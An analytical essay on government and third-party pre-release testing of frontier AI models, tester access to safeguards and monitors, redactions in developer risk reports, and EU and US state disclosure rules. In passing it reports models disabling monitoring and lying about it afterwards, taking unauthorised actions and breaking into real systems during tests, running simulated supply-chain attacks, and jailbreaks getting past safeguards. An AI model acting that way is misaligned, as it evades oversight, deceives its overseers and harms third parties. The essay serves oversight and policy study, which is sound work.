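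Technical problems may explain part of the difference between OpenAI's impression of o1 and the US institute's. The early version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, and the institutes' staff added simple mechanisms to help it recover. OpenAI attributed o1's low scores in its own tests largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions. METR, which tested another early version, estimated that about 70 percent of the failures it saw were probably spurious. All of these scores are better read as a lower bound on what o1 could do.

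The reports left out almost all of the expert opinion that only a government could contribute. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of what o1 and the other models had done, and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the models' strengths might mean for real operations. The institutes described this exercise but published none of the opinions. They also credited experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with help on biology, again without reporting their views.

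The British half of the o1 report also mentions other unpublished work. In additional testing of o1-preview, UK AISI had found that the model could warn a user when a technique might set off a security alert and advise on how to avoid that. The report covers this finding in one sentence and gives no method or numbers.

### Software and behaviour

The reports added least on software, where the developers had already published many scores. US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning program. Scores range from 0 for no improvement to 100 for matching the best human result. Sonnet's lead over its predecessor was not statistically significant, and o1 scored about the same as Sonnet.

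The comparison between companies was more useful. UK AISI found that o1 succeeded on 50 percent of its attempts at software tasks, compared with 67 percent for Sonnet, a competitor's model that was already on sale. Readers might have suspected this from the developers' own scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, where Anthropic reported 49.0 percent and OpenAI 40.9. But the companies had used different agent programs for that test, whereas UK AISI ran both models with its own.

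UK AISI also found that o1 did poorly on a group of tasks that required it to notice when a tool had given it a faulty result. It succeeded 24 percent of the time, while Sonnet and o1-preview both succeeded more than 70 percent of the time. The early version of o1 had general trouble with tools, which may explain part of the gap.

Unlike either joint report, OpenAI's card covers whether the model deceives people. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, put o1 in staged situations, instructed it to pursue a goal at all costs, and let it discover that its developers wanted something else. o1 tried to switch off what it took to be its monitoring in 5 percent of cases. When Apollo asked o1 about its misaligned actions afterwards, it nearly always denied them or made up an explanation. The institutes published nothing comparable, so the public learned more about deception from Apollo's tests, as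 reported by OpenAI, than from either government.

### How much weight the scores can bear

The institutes tested the upgraded Sonnet for both reports, which gives a rough check on their methods. Between November and December, its score rose from 32.5 to 35 percent on Cybench and from 36 to 46 percent on apprentice tasks, but fell from 57 to 49 percent on MLAgentBench. The November figures come from a pre-release version, which may have differed slightly from the released one. The tests also changed. US AISI raised its MLAgentBench limit from 60 turns to 100, and UK AISI went from 14 apprentice tasks to 13, so the ten-point rise on those tasks means Sonnet solved six instead of five.

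Differences of ten points or less between two models in these reports therefore deserve little trust unless other evidence supports them. The published error bars don't solve this problem because they reflect the choice of tasks and not the agent design, which the institutes warned could also change the results.

The institutes also reported other limits. They had access to each model for a "limited period", and expected ordinary users to find better techniques over time, including better ways to get around Sonnet's safeguards. They spent much less on each task than a human professional would have cost, so spending more might have raised the scores. UK AISI wrote that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's cyber capabilities in the time it had. The institutes called the findings preliminary in the web summary of the first report, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s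 Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

Both reports also include a disclaimer that the results do not indicate whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". This matters to anyone who expects government testing to determine whether a model can be released. The only verdicts came from the companies. Anthropic decided that Sonnet did not need stricter safeguards, and OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk overall, the highest rating at which its policy allowed release.

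### What only the governments reported, and what nobody did

The most important fact found only in a government report is how easily known attacks got past Sonnet's safeguards. The developer's system card did not disclose this serious weakness, so the finding supports government testing. It is weaker evidence for the value of confidential access. Several of the attacks were public, and they worked on a model that anyone could use from 22 October, so a competent outsider could have found much the same thing within days of release. The institutes mainly contributed by running the test independently and publishing the result.

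The other new facts are smaller: cyber scores that allow some comparison between companies, o1's apparent gain in cryptography, and Sonnet's failure at hacking tasks even with human help. UK AISI's private tasks and its staff's expertise mattered more for these findings, but early access was still not essential. Early access did let both developers hear the initial findings before they released their models.

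Neither the developers nor the institutes reported what came of that head start. The institutes told Anthropic their initial findings before it released Sonnet, but no document records a change to the model or its safeguards in response. Anthropic may have fixed something without reporting it, decided that weak safeguards were tolerable on a model it considered well short of catastrophic risk, or received the findings too late to act on them. Nobody published how long the institutes had access, which would help distinguish these explanations, or what biology or cyber score would have been high enough to delay a release.

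## What government testers are given that the public is not

For the 2024 reports, the American and British institutes had brief access to a nearly finished model. By the summer of 2025, they were also attacking safeguards that the companies were still building. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a list of what they had given the institutes for this work. Those models are now out of date, but the lists show what a government tester can have that a customer cannot.

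### The two lists

OpenAI described what it gave UK AISI for one task, attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work began in May 2025 and continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. By OpenAI's account, CAISI had a narrower role. It received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its staff understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. Anthropic published a single list covering both governments and did not say whether each received everything on it.

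| What testers received | From OpenAI | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased systems | CAISI: ChatGPT Agent. UK AISI: prototype systems | Systems at various stages of development |
| Prototype safeguards | UK AISI | Several early versions of its classifiers, the filters meant to catch jailbreaks |
| Helpful-only models | UK AISI | Yes |
| Safeguards partly off | UK AISI: selected protections and account bans switched off | Versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected |
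| Internal documents | UK AISI: policy guidance on biological misuse | Safeguard designs, known vulnerabilities, safeguards reports, detailed content rules |
| Monitoring tools | UK AISI: the written reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse | Live scores from the classifiers |

Both companies also gave government testers time with their staff. OpenAI's engineers met UK AISI about once a week and built special configurations for it as results came in. Anthropic kept daily communication channels open with the government teams during critical phases.

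The governments confirmed much less than this. UK AISI described its access in one sentence. NIST referred readers to the companies' posts and didn't mention models with reduced safeguards until May 2026, and then only in general terms. So the itemised lists rest on the companies' word. The companies had a reason to make their cooperation look extensive, but inventing an item would have been risky because both institutes knew what they had received and were publicly endorsing the posts. The listed items are probably accurate, but it's less clear that the lists are complete or that testers could use every item for the whole period.

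Press coverage doesn't help much in establishing what the testers were given. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* lists training data among the things the companies shared, but neither company's post mentions it. The article also attributes an early misjudgement to OpenAI's engineers, when OpenAI had attributed it to CAISI, so the mention of training data may well be another mistake.

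Neither list mentions a model's internal workings, such as activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer). Testers seem to have studied the models from outside, by sending requests and reading the responses. A November 2025 comparison of AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gives some direct support for this in Anthropic's case. It quotes the company as saying that outside evaluations use "API access", meaning the online interface through which software sends requests to a model.

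"Helpful-only" can also mean different things. OpenAI applied it to versions with "certain guardrails removed", which might leave others in place. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it means a version with no safeguards. These two products are the same model, and Mythos is the configuration for approved users, with looser restrictions. The card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none, yet it reports a test on a separate helpful-only variant. A developer's statement that a government had a model "without safeguards" therefore may not make clear which safeguards were removed.

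### What a user of the finished product cannot learn

A product like ChatGPT combines refusal training, classifiers, models that monitor for misuse, and bans for accounts that repeatedly trigger these safeguards. When a harmful request fails, the user generally can't tell which safeguard stopped it or whether the others would have.

Suppose, for example, that a product has three layers of defense that fail independently, each of which stops nine attacks in ten. One attack in 1,000 gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), or one in 100 if a layer breaks completely. Someone who makes 50 attempts has a 95 percent chance of failing every time if all three layers work and a 60 percent chance if one is broken, so 50 failures are weak evidence about whether a layer is broken. A tester who can switch off the other two layers would see about 5 of 50 attacks get past a working layer and all 50 get past a broken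 one.

Something similar happened with GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, although the tester was private. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its biological classifiers off, rarely refused a set of harmful requests that earlier models had refused in the same condition. Variants with full safeguards refused those requests throughout the assessment, so someone with access only to the full product would have had no sign that the model's own refusals had weakened.

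In practice, safeguard layers don't fail independently, since a disguise that fools a classifier may also fool a monitor. Testers therefore need access to the complete system as well. OpenAI found UK AISI's end-to-end tests especially useful because they exposed configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. An outsider could in principle have found some of those faults, but probably more slowly and with a growing risk of being banned.

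Helpful-only models let testers measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. That matters because safeguards may fail later, or someone may steal the model and run it without them. Anthropic said these models could also be used to score how harmful other models' answers are, and US AISI had already used a helpful-only Claude this way in 2024.

Prototypes are valuable mostly because testers get them before deployment. Government testers worked on several versions of Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before the company deployed them. OpenAI and UK AISI repeated a cycle in which the testers attacked a safeguard, the company strengthened it, and the testers attacked again. Customers see only the final version, so they can't know which weaknesses earlier versions had, or whether the developer fixed the underlying fault or only blocked the particular attack.

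With account bans off, a tester can continue even after sending hundreds of suspicious requests. OpenAI reported that by the end of the main testing period, developing an attack that worked across its whole system set off many moderation flags, enough that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned. UK AISI could therefore find weaknesses that a banned user would never reach, but for the same reason a weakness found this way may be much less dangerous in practice than it looks.

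With monitoring tools, a tester can see how close a failed attack came to succeeding, while a user can see only whether a request went through. If a change of wording lowers the classifier's score for a blocked request from 0.95 to 0.7, the tester knows the change helped, even though both versions failed. Government testers also built software that improves attacks automatically over many rounds, which presumably works much better when it can use these scores. The reasoning of OpenAI's monitor models is similarly useful because it can show what a monitor detected and what it missed.

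When a model answers an alarming question, the internal documents let testers tell whether a safeguard failed or the company decided to allow that answer. Outsiders argue about this constantly but can't settle it without reading the detailed rules. A list of known vulnerabilities also saves testers from spending a short period of access on rediscovering them.

### How long testers get, and how far in

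Access is often short. In the Future of Life Institute's comparison, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to GPT-5 before release was more than two weeks but no more than three. The three months of work with UK AISI are consistent with this, because they covered prototypes and two products and continued after ChatGPT Agent was on sale. OpenAI also reported that outside testing of GPT-5 did not finish until the model was already in broad use inside the company.

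Other developers reported longer access periods, but these are harder to connect to governments. According to Future of Life Institute figures, Google DeepMind's longest was more than three weeks and at most five, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI's was more than five weeks, for Grok 4. Neither company named its evaluators, though Google said they included civil society and commercial organisations. Both companies signed testing agreements with CAISI only in May 2026, so governments may not have taken part in this testing. The entry for Meta's Llama 4 is "Not Mentioned". The comparison gives no length for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but lists 22 September 2025 as the date UK AISI got access to an early version. The model went on sale on 29 September, so UK AISI had about a week before release if it could not start testing earlier.

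The 30-day maximum in the June 2026 executive order is longer than any period OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and is within the range Google gave.

The depth of access also varied. OpenAI and xAI had each given at least one outside evaluator a helpful-only or untuned model. Google's deepest access was to a model with its safety filters off but its refusal training still in place, and that training could hide some of the model's capabilities. Google and xAI also capped the number of requests testers could send, although at higher limits than paying customers get. A cap matters little for a few hundred exam questions but could seriously slow automated attacks, which may need many thousands of attempts. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which has worked with an academy under China's industry ministry, reported giving helpful-only access with no cap.

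Testers also have secrets to protect, especially governments with classified knowledge of weapons. Google, xAI and Z.ai reported that they do not log or keep what evaluators send and receive, and Anthropic reported that it uses settings that prevent storage. OpenAI offered the same on request, where technically possible. Without such terms, a government might hold back its most sensitive questions and so learn less.

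Little of this access is exclusive to governments. SecureBio, a private group, received a GPT-6.2 Astra variant with no biological safeguards in either the model or the surrounding system. Some customers also get partial access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos, which has looser safeguards than the version everyone else gets. The public accounts don't show approved customers receiving prototypes, internal rules or live scores.

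The US government has also received commercial information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that the company showed the government its plans and the models' capabilities before launch. At the government's request, OpenAI limited the first release to a small group of trusted partners, and it told the government who they were.

### Government tests in the 2026 system cards

In December 2024, OpenAI's system card for o1 gave the government tests one sentence and private evaluators several pages. By September 2026, OpenAI was giving government tests more space. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about two pages on UK AISI's tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) and another page on the institute's work on monitorability (how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning what it is doing). Apollo Research, which featured prominently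 in the o1 card, has less than a page in the alignment chapter.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, covered the two that followed in November. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a section on UK AISI's testing in the alignment chapter of Anthropic's card. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) lists a section in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on misaligned behaviour that the institute had found. OpenAI published that card on 17 November, the day it released the model.

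UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of the OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The institute ran the tests with cyber safeguards disabled and warned that the results therefore don't reflect the models as the public uses them.

| Model | Government body | Domain | Treatment in the card | Version and timing |
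|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June | US government | Plans and capabilities | Mentioned in the introduction | Shown before launch |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September | None in the summary or section headings | None | None under its own heading | Reportedly withheld from UK AISI before release |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | UK AISI | Alignment, monitorability | Two sections, about three pages in all | Cyber safeguards off in UK AISI's separate cyber tests |
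| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | UK AISI | Alignment | A section of its own, according to Mowshowitz | Access by the time of release, inferred from the card |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | UK AISI | Misaligned behaviour | A section on the findings, according to Mowshowitz | Cyber safeguards off in the separate cyber tests |

The sections under UK AISI's name in these cards are about the model's own conduct, which is surprising because the institute's official focus since February 2025 has been security and the joint reports of 2024 had nothing on deception. The change had begun by September 2025, when the institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tendencies such as protecting itself from shutdown and recognising that it was in a test. These sections may focus on conduct because developers find alignment results easier to publish than a government's findings on weapons. The institute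 may also be doing more alignment work.

In August, UK AISI reported that a model had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests. Anthropic confirmed in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the institute had tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards used on general-release models, and with internet access deliberately on. Nine of the model's 43 runs affected real people and organisations. By late September the institute was reporting the same kind of behaviour in simulation. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which OpenAI's model invented identities and inserted malicious code into simulated software projects, without touching a real system.

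There is therefore good documentation that safeguards-off testing continued into 2026, and for the OpenAI models it comes from the tester. When the testing took place relative to release is partly inference. A section in a system card published on release day implies that UK AISI had some version of the model beforehand. The cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra appeared two weeks after its release, and that work could have happened before or after the release.

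SecureBio published the exact timetable for its test of that model. The group got access on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later, received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. Of those 18 days of testing, only the last seven could have involved the updated versions, which were close to the product the public would use. A government tester might have had more or less time.

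The September gap in the table is harder to explain. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had never before been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. Ticong pointed out that the institute had been allowed to test Mythos 5 even though the US government had restricted that model to selected American organisations. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, which includes UK AISI sections, is dated two days after Anthropic's. The White House reportedly asked in September for new models to be withheld from Britain. UK AISI had presumably finished testing Astra by then, so the request may have affected only Anthropic. Alternatively, Anthropic may have had its own reasons for withholding the model, a month after the institute published its report on Mythos 5.

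Anthropic ran its own simulations of the behaviour that had caused the trouble. Ticong reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5, and that Anthropic warned against using the test to predict real-world behaviour.

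## What developers cut from published risk reports, and who reads the full text

Outsiders depend on a developer's own documents for matters that testing can't reveal, such as how well the developer protects a model from theft, and the published versions have gaps. Anthropic's risk reports are the most useful to study because the company marks its cuts, which lets readers tell a removed passage from a subject the report never covered.

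### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, requires a risk report every three to six months. It lists four reasons for redacting a report: legal or contractual duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The list is explicitly open-ended, so it rules out very little. Anthropic must disclose that each cut exists and aims to give a short reason, but warns that the reason will often be "very high-level".

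Anthropic's written standard for cutting commercial secrets used to be stricter. In a pilot report on whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage the work people gave them, Anthropic (2025) said it had cut commercially sensitive text where publishing would reveal secrets "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". The current policy's list of reasons for cutting text has no such test. Under that policy, outside reviewers, when there are any, instead judge whether the cuts strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and society's interest in transparency.

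| Reader | What version 3.4 promises |
|---|---|
| The public | A redacted report that discloses each cut |
| All staff with regular clearance | A minimally redacted report |
| At least 200 employees | The final report with nothing removed |
| The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board | The report as the chief executive approved it, with internal feedback |
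| An outside reviewer, if there is one | The sections under review, with only legally necessary cuts |
| Any government | No part of the full text |

Until July, the policy gave the unredacted report to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said it changed this because the company was growing rapidly and because some information relevant to the risk assessment might be too sensitive to circulate widely. The change weakens one of the policy's checks, which depends on employees who have read the full report objecting if the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred people is still a lot who could object, though the policy doesn't say who picks them.

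### When an outsider must see the full text

Anthropic has to get an outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it comes with a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, roughly a doubling of its pace. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Trust or the official responsible for the policy can decide that a report meets this description.

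Anthropic judged in August 2026 that its models had not reached the capability threshold, so heavy redaction alone could not have triggered a mandatory review of that month's report. The commitment seems broader in the policy's summary table, which lists outside review among the company's plans for highly capable models without mentioning redactions. But according to a footnote, the table only summarises commitments made elsewhere, so the narrower rule presumably applies.

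Since April 2026, the Trust has been able to request a review whether or not a report meets the two conditions. It did not use this power for the August report.

Reviewers who carry out a required review must know how tests of dangerous capabilities can mislead, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and should not depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation. They receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or architecture, but they can otherwise criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review. They must also say whether any of the cuts are material to their disagreements with the report, which is probably what a reader of the redacted version most needs to know.

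Since July, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. This lets biologists and security experts review the parts in their own fields, but it may also mean that no single outsider reads the whole argument.

### What the policy promises governments

Anthropic's policy does not promise any government the full text. Its closest commitment concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it will identify the most worrying ways someone might use its models to develop them, write recommendations for detecting and responding to such threats, and share this material with "policymakers". That material could leave out everything the company removed from its risk report.

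This is a little odd, because the same policy says that third parties would ideally govern AI and decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation. They could hardly judge an argument from a redacted version.

Governments may receive the full text anyway. In 2025, Anthropic gave British and American testers safeguards reports and lists of known vulnerabilities, and the policy leaves legally required disclosures to separate documents. A government agency might qualify as an outside reviewer, but it would then have to publish its comments, and the American center has stopped publishing its research.

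### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under the rewritten policy, is 102 pages long and focuses on Claude Opus 4.6. It rates the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the model as "very low but not negligible". In three footnotes to the chapter that argues for this rating, Anthropic states that it has redacted some content "for intellectual property protection". All three use the same wording, although they belong to quite different parts of the argument.

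One redaction follows the claim that Opus 4.6 makes too many mistakes to keep a goal hidden throughout a long series of tests. The public text gives examples of these mistakes, such as getting dates wrong and accidentally deleting files. The redacted text might contain more examples or details of how Anthropic uses the model, and readers can't tell whether it would make the claim more or less convincing.

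The footnote on training data is more frustrating. Anthropic considers the possibility that Opus 4.6 could slip harmful examples into the data used to train later models. Automatic filters cover "much, but not all" of that data, and staff also check samples by hand. The report counts this review as a moderately strong defence, but it doesn't disclose how large the gaps in the filters' coverage are or what the filters look for, which would help readers judge whether "moderate" is fair.

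The third footnote is in a short discussion of sabotage at other AI developers that use Claude. The policy gives the organisations Anthropic works with as an example of what the company may want to protect, so the missing passage might identify customers, though this is only a guess.

The public version also omits an entire appendix. The table of contents lists item 7.7 only as "[Appendix redacted]", between a description of Anthropic's protection levels and an appendix on protecting model weights, the files someone would have to steal to run the model themselves. This position suggests a security subject, but the appendices follow no strict order. The missing appendix and the next one both start on page 100 of the public version, so the page numbers don't show how long the original was.

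The report contains other possible traces of missing text, though they are probably leftovers from editing. It refers readers to "Appendix 7.12" for more on protecting model weights, but that material is in Appendix 7.8, and the last appendix is 7.9. In the biology chapter, the section numbers jump from 4.5.2.7 to 4.5.2.9. A company that marks the removal of part of a footnote has little reason to hide the removal of a whole section, but an outsider can learn little from the numbering alone about whether text was cut.

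The most important omission from the February report was probably a gap in safeguards rather than redacted text. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), roughly 50,000 people had access without these filters and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the exchanges and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retrospectively raised its February risk rating from very low to low.

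The gap was still open when Anthropic published the February report, and the company later said the report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk. Someone who read that report with every cut restored would have missed the problem too, because the full text can only disclose what the company has noticed. They would probably also have missed the problem with the training-data filters. The August report disclosed that filters meant to keep one set of harmful transcripts out of training had been misconfigured for several generations of models without anyone noticing.

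### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next full risk report on 14 August. The report was unusually frank about the company's failures, including the two just described, but Anthropic removed one incident entirely. Mowshowitz's long commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), places the cut in section 2.23.1.2.

The missing incident probably had something to do with monitoring, because it was cut from a section on how Anthropic monitors its models when its own staff use them. Other Claude models check samples of the activity, and researchers read about 50 of the most worrying cases each week. The public text does not show whether the monitors caught a model misbehaving or failed to catch it, and those would have nearly opposite implications for how safe the arrangement is.

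Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5, one of the models the report covers, access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's review took 24 minutes and opened by noting the conflict of interest. According to The Next Web, the review described the incident left out of the report as among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models. It argued that the company could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

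This reviewer's criticism deserves more weight than its praise would, because Anthropic chose to print the criticism and called it fair. Praise would deserve little weight, since the question was partly whether models like the reviewer can be trusted. Anthropic said that with more time it would have been worthwhile to address the review's two other criticisms in more detail, but it still left the incident out.

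Mowshowitz thought the report mildly reassuring overall, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. He worried that the missing incident might be worse than the published ones. He also noted that Anthropic called the safety failures it listed a "representative sample", which means there were others. The policy requires the company to disclose redactions, but a failure that was never in the draft would not show up as one. This selection may matter more than the redaction to someone estimating how often things go wrong at Anthropic.

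### What outside reviewers have seen

METR has read more of Anthropic's unpublished text than any other outsider whose access is well documented. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. Anthropic asked METR and its own stress-testing team whether the cuts were appropriate, and made further edits in response to their reviews.

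METR got more material when it reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was nearly identical to the sabotage chapter of the February risk report. It received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the stress-testing team's own review, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). It also had some independent evidence, including its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model can complete. These measurements may have been more useful than the five passages, which were still Anthropic's own account.

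METR reviewed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March. In its summary, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public version to resemble the later one, and promised another review if the changes affected its opinions. It made a similar promise in May, after two rounds of reviewing the February risk report's section on automated research. Outside review can therefore change what the public reads, even if Anthropic restores none of the redacted text.

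METR appears to have agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was low while finding parts of the argument too weak. This comes from PulseAugur, a news aggregator with machine-written summaries, so the details need some caution. According to PulseAugur, METR objected that the model's ability to recognise tests might undermine Anthropic's alignment assessment, and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected. The public report discusses both problems at length, so a careful outsider could have raised the same objections without seeing the redacted passages.

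In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), METR explains that it tries to point out where a conclusion in its reviews depends on material the public can't see. This helps readers who distrust unpublished evidence, because they can set those conclusions aside and see what remains.

Later in 2026, METR's access also led to a discovery before its review began. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models broke into real computer systems. It then planned an independent review with METR. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. By Anthropic's account, the company found this incident itself, but it might not have looked again if it hadn't been preparing transcripts for an outside reader.

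### How a reviewer differs from a government

Members of Congress had been asking about the same break-ins by letter. In a follow-up published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), they wrote that, by Anthropic's account, the earliest incident dated from April and went undetected for about three months. The break-in found during preparations for METR was three months older than that one. They also complained about the company's answer to a question on evidence beyond the transcripts. Legislators without a subpoena can only ask for answers, but METR was going to get the transcripts.

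In return for its access, a reviewer like METR owes the public a published judgement, and under the current policy a required review must also cover the redactions. A government official who reads the same passages usually has no duty to publish one. One independent reviewer who is free to publish may therefore tell outsiders more about whether the redactions hide anything important than several governments that stay silent.

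A government has advantages over METR in judging the risk itself. A description of Anthropic's security that looks adequate to METR might look weak to an intelligence agency that knows who is trying to steal the model. Governments can also act on what they read, whereas METR can only criticise. Except in the narrow case where review is mandatory, METR reads the full text because Anthropic or the Trust wants it to. The American and British testers are in much the same position as METR, but the EU's AI Office is not.

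### What other developers promise

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* makes a more direct promise to governments than Anthropic's policy does. The September 2025 version says the company aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of its critical capability levels and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. That information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. But Google decides whether these conditions are met, and the promise does not cover a dangerous capability that Google believes its safeguards have contained.

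The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to redact or summarise what it publishes about tests and safeguards to protect intellectual property or safety. For outside checks, the framework relies mainly on third-party evaluators and independent experts, whom OpenAI brings in when it thinks they are needed. In practice, OpenAI has gone further, for example by briefing the US government on GPT-5.6 before launch.

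## What the EU Code of Practice and US state laws make developers file in private

Laws in Europe and two American states stop developers from choosing who reads some of their unpublished documents. Most of the big American developers have agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53 but takes effect on 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, New York has opened registration, but developers do not yet have to file any reports with it.

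The EU's AI Office gets a long file on each model that goes on sale. Officials in California, and soon in New York, get short summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, plus reports of the worst accidents.

### What goes into a Model Report

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on how the Code works, Siméon Campos described Model Reports as "basically system cards" that companies have to give the AI Office. The two do cover roughly the same subjects. A signatory has to manage four risks by default: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. System cards already deal with much of this. But the Code's Safety and Security chapter, reproduced online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also asks for information that a developer has good reason to leave out of a public document.

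The first item is a description of the model. The signatory outlines the model's architecture, training method and data, how it differs from the company's other models, and how people have used it, including to build or oversee other models. The signatory must also list the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. Such a list would help with a case like Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes the safeguards on Mythos in two incompatible ways. Finally, the signatory gives the AI Office the rules for how the model should behave, such as which topics it should refuse, and the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything.

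To justify going ahead, the signatory must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it allowed, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. An official can check a few months later whether any of those conditions has occurred, which is hard to do with a general assurance that risk is low.

The signatory must also explain how it made the decision and whether input from outsiders, expressly including governments, played a part. A Model Report should therefore show whether a government's findings changed anything before release, although the company itself would be the source. The public record on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 lacks this information.

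The longest item covers the risk analysis and the tests. The signatory must submit all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how staff ran and scored the tests and how hard they tried to get the model to perform at its best. It must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks from the model at full capability. It must also describe the access and resources that its own testers and any outside evaluators had. If a company counts UK AISI among its outside evaluators, the AI Office could learn how long the British testers had with a model, which the public usually can't.

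For every relevant test, the report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. A system card may quote transcripts too, but the developer picks them. If a model misbehaves in one run out of ten, though, five random samples will contain no example of it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). With fifty samples, that would happen only about once in 200 times. The AI Office's right to ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples is therefore more useful than the original five.

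Under mitigations, the signatory describes every safety measure and its limitations. It also names the kinds of attacker its security should stop and explains how its security measures stop them. It adds a rough plan for the next six months, which rivals and thieves would want to read. The plan covers how the signatory intends to develop the model further, how the model's abilities might change, and which new safeguards it expects to need.

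A signatory to the Code of Practice must give the AI Office any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publication. The AI Office might therefore never see a finding that a British tester shared with a developer in confidence.

The Code expects signatories to have outside evaluators, unless the model is comparably safe to one already assessed or reasonable efforts to find an evaluator have failed. A signatory without any outside evaluator must justify this in its Model Report. The Future of Life Institute comparison of developers lists the kinds of access these evaluators should get, including access to a model's activations. That access is not on OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 lists for government testers.

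Under the last item, the signatory must tell the AI Office if its work on the model has changed the wider picture of risk, for example through a much more efficient architecture, a technique that makes it easier to train across many sites, or written reasoning that humans find harder to follow. This requirement has no real counterpart in a document about one product's safety. A company that found a cheaper way to build dangerous models would be reluctant to publish the method, probably with good reason.

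### When the report is due, and what can still be missing

A signatory must give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office does not approve the release and has no set period to read the report beforehand. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim version without delay that gives its reasons for proceeding and any changes to the wider risk landscape.

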